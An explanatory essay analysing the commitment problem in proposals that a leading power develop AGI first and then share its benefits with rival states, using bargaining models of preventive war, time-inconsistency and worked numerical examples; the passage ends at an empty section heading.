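# Promises to share the benefits of AI dominance: the commitment problem between a leading power and its rivals

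## What is the commitment problem in a promise to lead in AI and then share?

Several people who build or write about advanced AI want one country, or an alliance of countries, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) well ahead of everyone else and then share the gains with other countries. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and the lead might extend to the superintelligence that could follow it. The benefits shared might be income, medicines and other technology, access to the AI systems, or a say over them. Giving other countries any of these is called benefit-sharing.

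The leading state (the leader) asks the states behind it (the laggards) to stop competing, or at least to stand aside, and promises them a share of the benefits later. By then, the leader may be so strong that nobody can force it to share. A laggard can foresee this and turn down the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it. Good intentions don't solve the problem, because the laggards have to believe that the leader will keep its promise when the time comes. By then it may have a new government, new fears and no need for anyone's cooperation.

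### The proposals

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one version of such a promise, an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It would then use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer the benefits to a widening circle of countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy (the carrot). The adversaries would join last, when most of the world had sided with the coalition and they would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

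The benefits would be large if Amodei's guesses are right. In his "dream scenario", the developing world grows by 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. He says this would not happen by default. The figures also concern poor countries, not the countries that might fight over the outcome.

Leopold Aschenbrenner would make the offer to rivals later in the sequence, and he describes it more bluntly. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, and would probably be enough to disarm a nuclear power. He therefore wants the democracies to build a lead of, say, two years. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer to guarantee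 noninterference in the affairs of China and other adversaries and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them, in exchange for a nonproliferation regime and safety norms. He expects the adversaries to accept because they will have no other option. He would offer the deal to avoid a feverish standoff or a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western effort.

Both men cite the same precedent, the American offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits on its military use. Aschenbrenner adds that American military power ultimately underwrote that bargain. That power did back the recipients' obligations, but it does little to explain what would have made the United States deliver the help it promised.

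Versions of the promise restated in 2026 still call for a lead but attach more conditions to sharing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and describes a lead as a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states". In its preferred scenario, the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition, and China waits until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American laboratories release in 2028. The paper supports safety talks with Chinese experts but does not set out a share of the benefits for China. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described a coalition whose members share chips freely with each other, deny them to adversaries, and use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's economic benefits "within the coalition". Ideally the whole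 world would join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so a one-party state could enter only by giving up tools that its rulers may see as necessary for their security. If such states stayed out, the coalition would aim to contain and outcompete them.

Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, disputes the premise that superintelligence must make the country that develops it an untouchable hegemon, and argues for sharing the benefits, and even some power over the most capable systems, with rivals. The commitment problem is a narrower objection than either of these, and it would apply even to a leader that made its offer sincerely.

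### Why war is a puzzle

If two governments could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and asked what stops rational leaders from reaching one.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, such as territory or, here, the future income from AI. The stronger side has an 80% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. The stronger side can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting. The weaker side can expect 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so it would concede up to 90 to avoid war. Any division that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 is therefore better for both than fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width, 20, equals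 the war's combined cost to both sides.

*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014), a set of university lecture notes, gives the general form. Let p be the stronger side's chance of winning, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to the stronger and the weaker side, as fractions of the prize. The stronger side will not accept a share below p − cA, and the weaker side will not concede more than p + cB, so there are divisions both prefer to war whenever war costs more than peace. One side's grievance over the current division does not by itself rule out a deal. Suppose the stronger side holds only 50 today and would rather fight than live with that. The weaker side would rather hand over another 20 than face an attack, so the border moves without a war.

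The model is very simple: it treats each state as one person and assumes that both know the odds and that keeping the peace costs nothing. Slantchev relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Leaders may prefer to fight, for instance, if they collect the gains of a war while others bear the losses. If the armed forces that hold a settlement in place are expensive to maintain, there may be no bargaining range at all. The simple version is still enough for a first look at promises, because it shows that each state's share depends on what it could do if talks broke down.

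### Why bargaining fails

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might still fight, and a third that he thinks less important.

The first obstacle to a deal is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. If the weaker side in the example believes that the odds are even, it expects 40 from a war and will concede no more than 60, while the stronger side insists on at least 70. AI makes this problem worse in one respect. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can reveal roughly how much computing capacity a rival has but not which algorithms it runs, and that outsiders will know even less once developers keep their best models internal for longer. Spies inside the leading project would narrow this information gap.

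The lesser reason is indivisible stakes, where two states both want something they cannot usefully split, such as a holy site. Delaney agrees with Fearon that this is rarely the deciding factor, since most conflicts involve several issues that states can trade against each other, and the states can always draw lots. Supremacy in AI looks indivisible because two states cannot both be dominant, but the income and medicines are easy to divide. If the states drew lots for supremacy, the loser would have to trust the winner afterwards, which raises the remaining reason, the commitment problem.

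That reason is the inability to commit. Here both sides may know the odds perfectly and the prize may be as divisible as money, and the deal still fails, because the balance of power behind it is about to change. Slantchev notes that even a side certain to lose a war can hold on to something, since it can still make victory expensive. His formula shows how much, and what happens when victory also becomes cheap:

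| Situation | Leader's chance of winning | War cost to leader | War cost to laggard | Least the leader accepts | Left for the laggard, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dominance | 80% | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Leader certain to win | 100% | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Leader certain to win, at no cost | 100% | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The bottom row is close to what Aschenbrenner predicts, since he writes of a leader able to obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". Suppose that the leader, while the odds are still 80%, promises the laggard 20 out of every future 100, a reasonable offer in the middle of the present range. Once the leader is dominant, it can keep the 20 without penalty. A laggard that foresees this will value the promise only as much as it trusts the leader's goodwill. Whether it should fight early then depends on how much it would lose by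 waiting and how destructive the war would be.

Ordinary treaties face a milder form of the same difficulty. Delaney argues that an agreement works only if breaking it has serious consequences, and that these come mainly from other countries, which withdraw trade and military cooperation. This threat restrains states only slightly at the best of times. By definition, it does not restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to secure its preferred outcome against all rivals and to keep that position. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain such an advantage. One reader replied that the chance is below 10%, because it is very hard to remove a rival's second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike). The severity of the problem depends heavily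 on who is right, but a laggard can fear the leader without being certain that it would gain a decisive advantage.

Delaney also argues that rivals cannot accept a leader's superintelligence because of how the leader might use it. If the leader could guarantee that it would not trample on others and would share the abundance, most governments should find that very attractive compared with nuclear war. This peaceful bargain would be generous, but rivals lack a reason to believe the leader would keep it.

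Advocates of leading and then sharing accept most of this reasoning when the promise comes from someone else. Aschenbrenner dismisses an arms control treaty between the United States and China as fanciful, because either party would gain too much by breaking it. He allows that the Chinese Communist Party might leave other countries alone if it had superintelligence, but he advises against betting on it. Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States. His deal does give a state less reason to cheat than the treaty would, because a state that breaks the treaty may win the race, while the state that promises to share would already have won it. The winner may well be generous, but its rival still has no way to make it share.

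### Leaving a rival alone and giving it a share

Aschenbrenner's deal combines a promise of noninterference, meaning that the leader won't attack or coerce its rivals, with a promise to share the benefits of AI. These promises fail in different ways, so a lagging power has good reason to assess them separately.

A negative assurance is a promise by the leader not to do something. On an ordinary day the leader gives up nothing by keeping it, a breach is usually an identifiable event, and the laggard may be able to enforce it with its own strength. If some of the laggard's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, attacking would still be ruinous for the leader, which gives it a selfish reason to keep its word. This is the difference between the middle and bottom rows of the table.

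A promise to share requires the leading state to make transfers every year for as long as its advantage lasts, even though it no longer needs anything in return. The laggard's bargaining chip was its restraint during the race, and it has already delivered that. The leader can also cut back without openly reneging. It can send older models, slow the service down, add conditions or claim a security concern, and whether each step breaks the promise will be arguable. The laggard's weapons do not help much, because nobody will readily believe a threat of nuclear war over a late shipment of medicine. However, if AI makes the leader many times richer, a transfer that transforms the recipient could cost the leader very little relative to its wealth, and a mildly benevolent government might keep it up out of habit. But a rival would be relying on the leader's character, which is a poor basis for security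 policy.

Negative assurances are less simple than they first look, because the proposals themselves involve interfering with rivals. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. A leader that decides who may build superintelligence has to inspect other countries' AI programmes and perhaps shut them down, which those countries will call interference. Amodei goes further in his 2024 essay. He looks forward to democracies supplying information and AI services that autocracies "lack the technical ability to block or monitor", and to AI that coaches dissidents in toppling dictators. Many readers will welcome this, but a ruling party weighing the offer would see a coalition that proposes both to share benefits with it and to help bring it down. Such a government might reasonably value an assurance of being left alone much more than the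 benefits.

The promise's credibility also depends on what the leader shares. Cures for disease would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged and the recipient dependent on the leader for more. Chips, unrestricted copies of the best models or a binding vote on their use would shift power towards the laggard, giving it some ability to hold the leader to the rest of the bargain. Sharing these would make the promise easiest to believe, but a leader whose strategy depends on staying ahead is least willing to give them up. Both the 2024 and the 2026 versions of Amodei's plan, for example, begin by denying adversaries chips.

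### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American companies hold the lead for now. In May 2026, Anthropic reported estimates that put the best US systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It called the estimates uncertain, and as one of the companies in the race, it has an interest in how people read them. The commitment problem would be the same if China were ahead, because Washington would be just as likely to disbelieve a Chinese offer to lead and then share.

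The two governments have little practice making promises to each other about AI. China Books Review's *Before parity* counts one official dialogue on AI under the Biden administration, held in Switzerland near the end of its term, and various back-channel discussions. It credits that administration with perhaps the most important commitment so far, a pledge to refrain from giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

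China Books Review also describes a leader-level discussion of AI safety between the two countries as overdue. Such talks could do much to reduce the problem of private information, since one government could explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. They would do much less to solve the commitment problem, because the laggard could use them to complain if the leader broke its word, but a dominant leader could stop attending.

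The commitment problem is worse the longer the leader expects to stay ahead. China Books Review assumes that China will match the United States, and urges the United States to shape norms during the narrow window before then and to combine "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a selfish reason to treat its rival well, because it will soon need the same treatment in return. Amodei's entente is meant to turn a temporary advantage into a durable one, and the more it succeeds, the weaker that reason becomes.

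## When does a coming shift in power make fighting now better than trusting a promise?

A laggard that doesn't believe the leader's promise still has to decide whether to fight. War is expensive, and a poor share of the benefits of AI may well be better than a lost war. Fearon worked out when fighting is the better choice by extending his bargaining model to many periods and letting the balance of power change after the first.

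### Fearon's inequality

Call the rising state A and the declining state B. In the case of AI, A is the leader and B is the laggard. They dispute a prize that yields 1 every year, forever. Each year A demands a share of it, and B either accepts the remainder or goes to war. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. A wins with probability p₁ if they fight this year, and with a higher probability p₂ if they fight in any later year. Whatever the outcome, B loses c_B by fighting, measured in the same units, so a loss of 4 equals four years' worth of the prize. Both states know all this.

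They also value a payment less the later it comes. The discount factor, δ, is the weight they put on a payment one year away. At δ = 0.9, a payment of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. The prize, which pays 1 every year starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

To solve the model, we start with next year. If B fought then, it could expect a payoff of (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c_B. A has no reason to leave B more than this, so it demands a yearly share of p₂ + c_B(1 − δ). The second term is there because A can take more without a war when B would suffer more in one.

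Now go back to this year. A wants to avoid an attack while it is weak, so it may let B have the whole of the current year's prize. It has nothing more to give today, and B can already work out the terms it will face later. B therefore attacks when the value of war today exceeds a full year's prize plus the discounted value of those later terms:

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B > 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c_B]

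Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling gives Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

The left side measures the power B loses by waiting, and the right side measures what it saves by not fighting today. That saving is small because B loses c_B in the war if it fights now, and if it waits, A's harsher terms take nearly as much from it a year later.

Suppose A has an even chance of winning today and a 95% chance next year, with δ = 0.9. The left side of the inequality is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.355, and the right side is 0.01 × c_B. Taken literally, this implies that B attacks unless war costs it more than 35.5. That can't be right, because the whole prize is worth only 10 and B could always surrender it.

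The formula goes wrong because it lets A demand more than the entire prize. A's later demand is 0.95 + 0.1 × c_B, which reaches the entire prize when c_B is 0.5. If war would cost B more than that, A takes everything from next year on. Waiting then gives B only the first year's prize, a total of 1, while fighting today gives it 5 − c_B. B therefore attacks whenever war costs it less than 4, or 40% of everything at stake, even though A has offered it the whole first-year prize.

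This motive weakens as the shift proceeds. If A's chance of winning is already 80% when B decides whether to attack, war today is worth only 2 − c_B to B, and B attacks only if c_B is below 1. A laggard has the most reason to fight while most of the leader's advantage is still to come, because it still has much to protect.

### Fear of the later peace

In this model B attacks because it expects peace on bad terms, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon gives the example of the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had considerable bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. A state that had come to rely on a rival's AI systems would be in a similar position, and a promise not to invade would do little to reduce the rival's bargaining power.

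This problem can arise even if A has no bad intentions. In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and both want to avoid the costs of war. B distrusts A's promise because A will have an incentive to demand more once it is stronger. A rising state with a strong and lasting preference for generosity would behave differently, but Fearon's A doesn't have that preference, and B would need some reason to believe its rival had it.

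In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could press its interests in the Balkans and unsettle Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there in return for peace. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, since Austria would later have had to accept whatever a stronger Russia did. He doesn't claim that this caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

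Fearon also notes that the declining side, B, cannot commit itself either. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not collapse and it would have no need to fight today. But by then fighting a much stronger A will look like a bad idea, and A knows it. A rival's threat to resist a dominant AI power later has the same problem as the leader's promise to share, since whoever makes it will have reason to go back on it when the time comes.

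A war fought because of a coming shift in power is a preventive war. The survey *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) distinguishes it from preemptive war, which a state launches to forestall an attack it believes is imminent, and which requires some advantage in striking first. A preventive war requires only an expected change in the long-term balance of power. The distinction matters because calming a crisis can remove the fear of an imminent attack without changing the long-term trend.

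### Powell's condition

Fearon makes the strong assumption that the rising state, A, sets the terms every year. This is unfavourable to promises, because A gives B as little as it can. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell worked out the most that a rising state could credibly promise, and from that derived a condition that doesn't depend on who makes the offers.

Let M_B be what B can secure by fighting now, M_A what A can secure by fighting next year, and V the value of the whole prize. Next year A will not settle for less than M_A, because it could fight and get that much. Any promise today that would leave it with less is therefore empty, however solemnly it makes it. B needs at least M_B to stay at peace. Bargaining must break down when the two claims, with A's discounted by a year, add up to more than there is to divide:

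M_B + δM_A > V

In Powell's rearranged version of the condition, war follows if the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could get by fighting.

In the running example, let war cost each state 1. B can secure 5 − 1 = 4 by fighting now, and A can secure 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 by fighting next year, which is worth 7.65 today. These claims add up to 11.65, more than the prize of 10, so no promise can satisfy both states. If war costs each state 2, the claims fall to 3 and 6.75, a total of 9.75, and a deal is just possible. The break-even cost is about 1.87 each, less than half the threshold of 4 in Fearon's version. The table compares what B gets by attacking with what it gets by waiting, first if A dictates the later terms and then if A concedes everything it credibly can.

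| War cost to each state | B attacks now | B waits, A dictates later terms | B waits, A concedes all it credibly can | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.35 | War under any terms |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.25 | War only if A dictates |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.15 | War only if A dictates |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5.95 | Peace |

When the cost of war is between 1.87 and 4, whether there is war depends on how much bargaining power B keeps after the shift. In this range, a sharing arrangement could make waiting better than fighting if it gave the laggard real leverage over later terms, and not just a schedule of gifts. Below 1.87, the leader would have to limit its own rise or find someone able to enforce the bargain to avoid war.

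The design of the negotiations can achieve less when the leader's expected advantage is more decisive. If A is certain to win next year and victory costs it nothing, it can secure the full 10 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise B anything after the first year. B then gets at most 1 from peace, even on the most favorable assumptions about bargaining, and 5 − c_B from war, so it attacks whenever war costs it less than 4.

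The result also depends on how one models the losses from war. Fearon uses a fixed amount, which matters less as states become more patient, because they value the future prize more while the loss stays the same. In Powell's main version, war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. When states are very patient, war then follows if A's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rise has to exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. In Powell's version, then, the prospect of a sufficiently destructive war deters the laggard whether or not it trusts the promise.

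### When the concession itself shifts the balance

Powell found the same mechanism in several conflicts that look quite different, including those over indivisible stakes. Fearon had listed indivisible stakes as a separate cause of war, but Powell counts them as a commitment problem too, because the two sides could draw lots and the loser could then refuse to honour the result.

First-strike advantages work in a similar way. A state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to attack first, and so shifts the balance against itself. For very patient states, the threshold is again d/(1 − d), but the shift is now the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first.

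Bargaining over a source of military power is the closest parallel to the AI proposals. A state may be willing to hand over a strategic territory if its rival will demand nothing further, but the loss leaves it weaker and the rival can then ask for more. Baliga and Sjöström call this danger Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders. Such payments make the recipient stronger, so appeasement can make it a bigger threat. In a bargain where one power leads in AI and then shares the benefits, the laggard makes a similar concession when it stops competing, because it helps the leader become dominant and must then trust the leader to share.

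In a later model that Powell discusses, Fearon showed that states never fight if power changes smoothly with each concession. The stronger side asks for a little more each time, always leaving its opponent indifferent between accepting and fighting. War becomes possible when a single concession shifts power suddenly, as giving up a mountain pass might. In Fearon's version, any jump could be enough if the states are very patient, because the fixed cost of fighting then becomes almost negligible to them. Powell replaced that fixed cost with a fraction d of the prize and found that only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) ensures war. He considers a jump that large less plausible for most territory.

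A laggard would therefore do better to slow its programme in stages, each matched by a concession from the leader, than to give it up at once in return for later benefits. This works only if each stage shifts power slightly. If crossing some threshold in AI capability brings most of the military advantage at once, the last stage before it would shift too much power for the laggard to rely on the leader's promises. Even a gradual arrangement that keeps the peace lets the balance of power change, and the conceding state may still end up with very little. Many governments would choose that over war, but it would not amount to sharing the benefits.

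### Slow shifts

Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow shifts in power can also cause war if they last long enough. Powell's condition compares one period with the next, and readers of this literature have often taken it to mean that only rapid shifts are dangerous.

A deal can fail because the rising state, A, has only one year's prize to hand over each year, and the compensation B wants may be worth many years of it. A must therefore promise to keep compensating B long after A has become strong, and B has to consider what A could claim at every later date, not only next year. The deal fails if A's claim at any future date, discounted to the present, exceeds what would be left after giving B its war value today.

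In one example, power shifts from 50% to 95% at 5 points a year for nine years, and the states discount each year's delay by a factor of 0.99, so that the prize is worth 100. Over one year, the claims add up to 50 + 54.45 = 104.45 before subtracting any cost of war, and war is certain only if it would destroy less than about 4% of the prize. Over all nine years, the claims add up to 50 + 86.8 = 136.8, and war follows if it would destroy less than about 27%. A test based only on annual changes would therefore miss the cases between about 4% and 27%, which are most of the range in which war follows.

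Whether the same slow shift causes war depends on how patient the two sides are. With the original discount factor of 0.9, it causes no war, however little fighting destroys, because A's eventual strength is too far off to matter much today. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether a gradual AI transition is safe or dangerous without knowing how far ahead governments look. Leaders who expect to leave office in a few years may discount the future heavily, while a ruling party that intends to govern for generations may not.

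Powell describes another reason to fight. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending so much on arms that a war to remove the threat looks cheaper. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the indefinite cost of deterrence might drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". He added that they might then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required starting the war at the best moment. The United States kept paying for deterrence instead. A laggard that could match a leader's spending on AI only at ruinous expense would face the same choice. It might value a believable promise of restraint more than a large transfer, because the promise would let it stop spending.

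### When the shift is a choice

These models treat the change in power as something neither state chooses, like population growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reach a quite different conclusion in *Known Unknowns* (2014) because they argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government decides to make.

Suppose B can see what A is building before it shifts power. If the project would shift power enough to justify a war, B would attack, and A, expecting this, doesn't start it. If the project is too small to be worth a war, B tolerates it. Either way there is no fighting. In the running example with war costs of 1, A can expect 4 if B attacks it today and 5 if it builds nothing and keeps an even split, so A does better not to start. The inequality still holds, but where it previously predicted war, it now means that B's threat to attack deters A.

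Debs and Monteiro therefore conclude that preventive war over such an investment can happen only if one side is unsure whether the other is making it. If A can build in secret, it may hope to reveal its new power only once it is too late for B to prevent it. B knows this and may attack on suspicion. If A never built, B would have no reason to attack, and then A would be tempted to build. Neither state can therefore follow a predictable policy, and B will sometimes attack when A is not building anything.

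They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit an innocent target. The threat of an effective attack deters most real projects, so more of the remaining suspicious cases are false alarms. The attacker still can't ignore them, because doing so would remove the deterrent.

Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. American leaders expected to win quickly and with little loss, and they thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would greatly restrict what the United States could do in the region. The evidence that Iraq was building a bomb was ambiguous. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, acknowledged the uncertainty in September 2002 but argued that the United States should not wait for proof in the form of a mushroom cloud. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

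On Debs and Monteiro's account, Iraq's lack of a programme doesn't show that the decision to invade was irrational, given what its makers believed about the costs and the stakes. That defence depends on those beliefs, and the war cost far more than its planners had expected. With a higher estimate, the same ambiguous evidence would not have been enough to justify invading. Many historians also give more weight to other motives, such as removing Saddam Hussein for its own sake. The case shows that a government can start a preventive war without proof that power is shifting, but it is weaker evidence that the model explains why this government did.

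AI development is an investment in Debs and Monteiro's sense because, unlike population growth, it depends on decisions. Companies and governments choose to buy chips, build data centres, connect power stations and train larger models, and they can stop. A laggard that could see the leader's programme and carry out an attack with tolerable consequences might therefore deter part of the programme, instead of having to choose between an early war and an empty promise.

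It is doubtful that a rival would see the shift coming, or that it could credibly threaten to attack. Satellites can't detect algorithms, so a rival could watch every known facility and still miss a breakthrough that takes the leader past an important threshold. And if the leader has nuclear weapons, it may not believe the rival would attack, in which case it keeps building and power shifts without a war.

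A bomb programme is also easier to give up than an AI programme, because a state that halts its most advanced AI work may lose medicines, income and a commercial lead as well as a weapon. Stopping it therefore takes a larger threat. The laggard may also want some of those benefits itself, since AI could enlarge the economy that the two states are dividing. Inspections that separated civilian from military work would make deterrence easier for both, but the same model can often do either kind of work.

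## Why might a dominant AI power break a promise to share?

In Fearon's model, the rising state breaks its promise because it takes whatever it can get. Real governments are not always so greedy, and one that had just won the AI race might want to share. But even a well-meaning government whose aims stay the same can have good reason to abandon its own plan.

### The best plan to announce

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), gives the example of patents. A government that wants new medicines promises patents, which let inventors charge high prices for some years. Once a medicine exists, the public would be better off if other firms could copy it at once, so the government would like to cancel the patent. Firms that expect this won't invest. The government's plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan when announced but no longer the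 best when the time comes to carry it out.

Kydland and Prescott argue that a government may break a promise to honour a firm's patent even if it wants what the public wants, never changes its aims and considers the whole future. By the time the government decides whether to honour the patent, the firm has already done its research, and nothing makes the government take account of how the firm's expectations affected that research.

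A laggard that stops competing does its part of the deal before the leader does. Suppose the leader promises it 20% of the gains from AI, because the laggard wouldn't stop for less. The leader also cares a little about the laggard's people, and would give them 6% without any promise. During the race, promising 20% is worthwhile because it gets the laggard to hold back. Afterwards, the leader has already benefited from that restraint, and the amount it most wants to give is 6%. This can happen even if nobody in the leader's government lied or changed their mind. The laggard should therefore expect 6%, plus whatever outside pressure can add.

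Governments honour most patents because they want companies to keep developing medicines and because courts would stop a minister who cancelled them. *Rules vs. Discretion* (St. Louis Fed, 2003) explains that economists often recommend rules that limit policymakers' choices in advance. Someone has to enforce those rules, though, and no court could give orders to a dominant AI power. The dominant power might still want the laggard to stay out of advanced AI, but by then it could enforce this itself without sharing the benefits.

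William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that states should make agreements to share power before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so both could gain by agreeing now that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has this incentive to agree. The opportunity may close even earlier, because a state that becomes confident of winning has less reason to insure itself against losing.

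### What usually holds a state to its word

States keep many agreements without a court because breaking them is costly later. Let b be the yearly value to the leader of everything the laggard does for it, such as trading, sharing intelligence and keeping the peace. Let s be the yearly cost of the promised share. If the leader stops paying, the laggard withdraws its cooperation from the following year onwards. By keeping its word the leader gains b − s every year, and by breaking it the leader gains b once. It therefore does better to pay as long as

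s ≤ δb

where δ is again the weight on a payment one year away. With δ = 0.9 and b = 30, the leader would pay up to 27, so a promise of 20 holds. If dominance reduces b to 10, it will pay no more than 9. It then has a reason to cut the share without ending it, and a laggard that still receives 9 may prefer to accept the cut than to break off relations.

How far b falls depends on what the leader still needs from other countries. Trade probably keeps some of its value, since even a country with excellent AI needs materials like copper. But if AI lets the leader make most of what it used to import, and its home market outgrows everyone else's, losing a foreign market will hurt it much less.

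The lagging power's ability to retaliate depends on how quickly it could catch up. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen suggests that China could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke their agreement. This threat is useful while China could still catch up. But after several years in which American AI systems had helped to build better ones, China might restart too late to close the gap.

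A leading power that cheated one country would risk its reputation with others, which might then refuse to make deals with it. A decisive advantage would weaken this penalty, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, don't think it would disappear. A leader that broke its word might have to rule as a tyrant instead of being a "beacon of prosperity", and it might prefer not to. They doubt that this would be enough by itself to make the promise credible.

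### The power-shift problem

Patell and Guest study a promise by the United States not to "trample" its rivals, meaning not to threaten their survival. They name two problems with such a promise, and both also apply to a promise to share.

The power-shift problem is that a penalty has to deter the leader later, when it may be much richer and stronger than when it made the promise. Suppose a country with a yearly output of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, agrees to forfeit $1 trillion if it breaks its promise. That is more than 3% of its output today. If AI makes its economy ten times larger, the same penalty is only about 0.3% of its output, and its government might consider that a reasonable price for getting out of the agreement.

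The laggard can also infer less than usual from the leader's past conduct. A country may have kept its agreements for decades because other states could retaliate if it broke them, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do once they can't.

In Patell and Guest's model, a public commitment restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominating its rival. If the penalty were smaller, the government could act with restraint until it became dominant, then break its promise. For a promise to share, such as one to keep sending medicine, a smaller penalty should be enough, because a leader that breaks it saves only the cost of the transfer. Even that penalty is hard to impose, however, because breaches are so easy to dispute.

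### The type-shift problem

A state may also break its promise because officials leave office, or because those who stay come to want different things, particularly as dominance begins to look achievable. Patell and Guest raise this as an objection to the standard theory of signalling, in which each state has a fixed "type", such as restrained or aggressive, that its actions reveal. No modern government has held as much power as AI dominance would bring, so rivals have no experience to go by and may assume the worst.

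They give a simple condition for when this matters. Let p be the chance that a restrained government has turned aggressive by the time it is dominant. Let V_B be what the laggard would then lose, and c what a preventive war would cost it now. The laggard prefers peace only if

p ≤ c/V_B

If the laggard would lose 10 units from betrayal and 4 from war, it can tolerate up to a 40% chance of betrayal. If the leader has a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year and never turns back, the chance that it has turned passes 40% in the tenth year. A promise that is quite safe under one president could therefore be too risky to accept over three.

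Better information about today's leaders can't show whether their successors will keep a promise to share. Delaney hopes that advances in lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. That would expose a government that was lying, but it couldn't test a successor who had not yet taken office.

The successor might come to power through a coup. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who control it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. A company, a project leader or part of the security establishment could then stage a coup much more easily. A race makes this more likely because the developers work quickly and in secret, with little oversight. After a coup, the laggard could depend on people who never agreed to share and had overthrown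 the government that made the promise.

Patell and Guest model only the case in which the leader's government becomes less generous. Governments also become more generous, so a laggard facing a hostile leader might reasonably hope for a friendlier government. But that hope is a poor reason to wait if a single aggressive government can do damage that a later, friendlier one can't undo.

### Spending the gains at home

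Even if the same people stay in office with the same aims, their voters may want the money. If AI puts many people out of work, they will need support, and taxpayers and the armed forces will also want some of the gains. The foreigners promised a share have no vote. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. A Chinese government would not face an election, but it would have indebted provinces and an ageing population to support.

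The US government might not own the benefits it had promised to share. Justen notes that they may go mainly to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, leaving the government with little more than higher tax revenue. To send China its share, the government would then have to spend public money on a rival, and any later Congress could refuse to approve the spending.

### Could abundance make sharing cheap?

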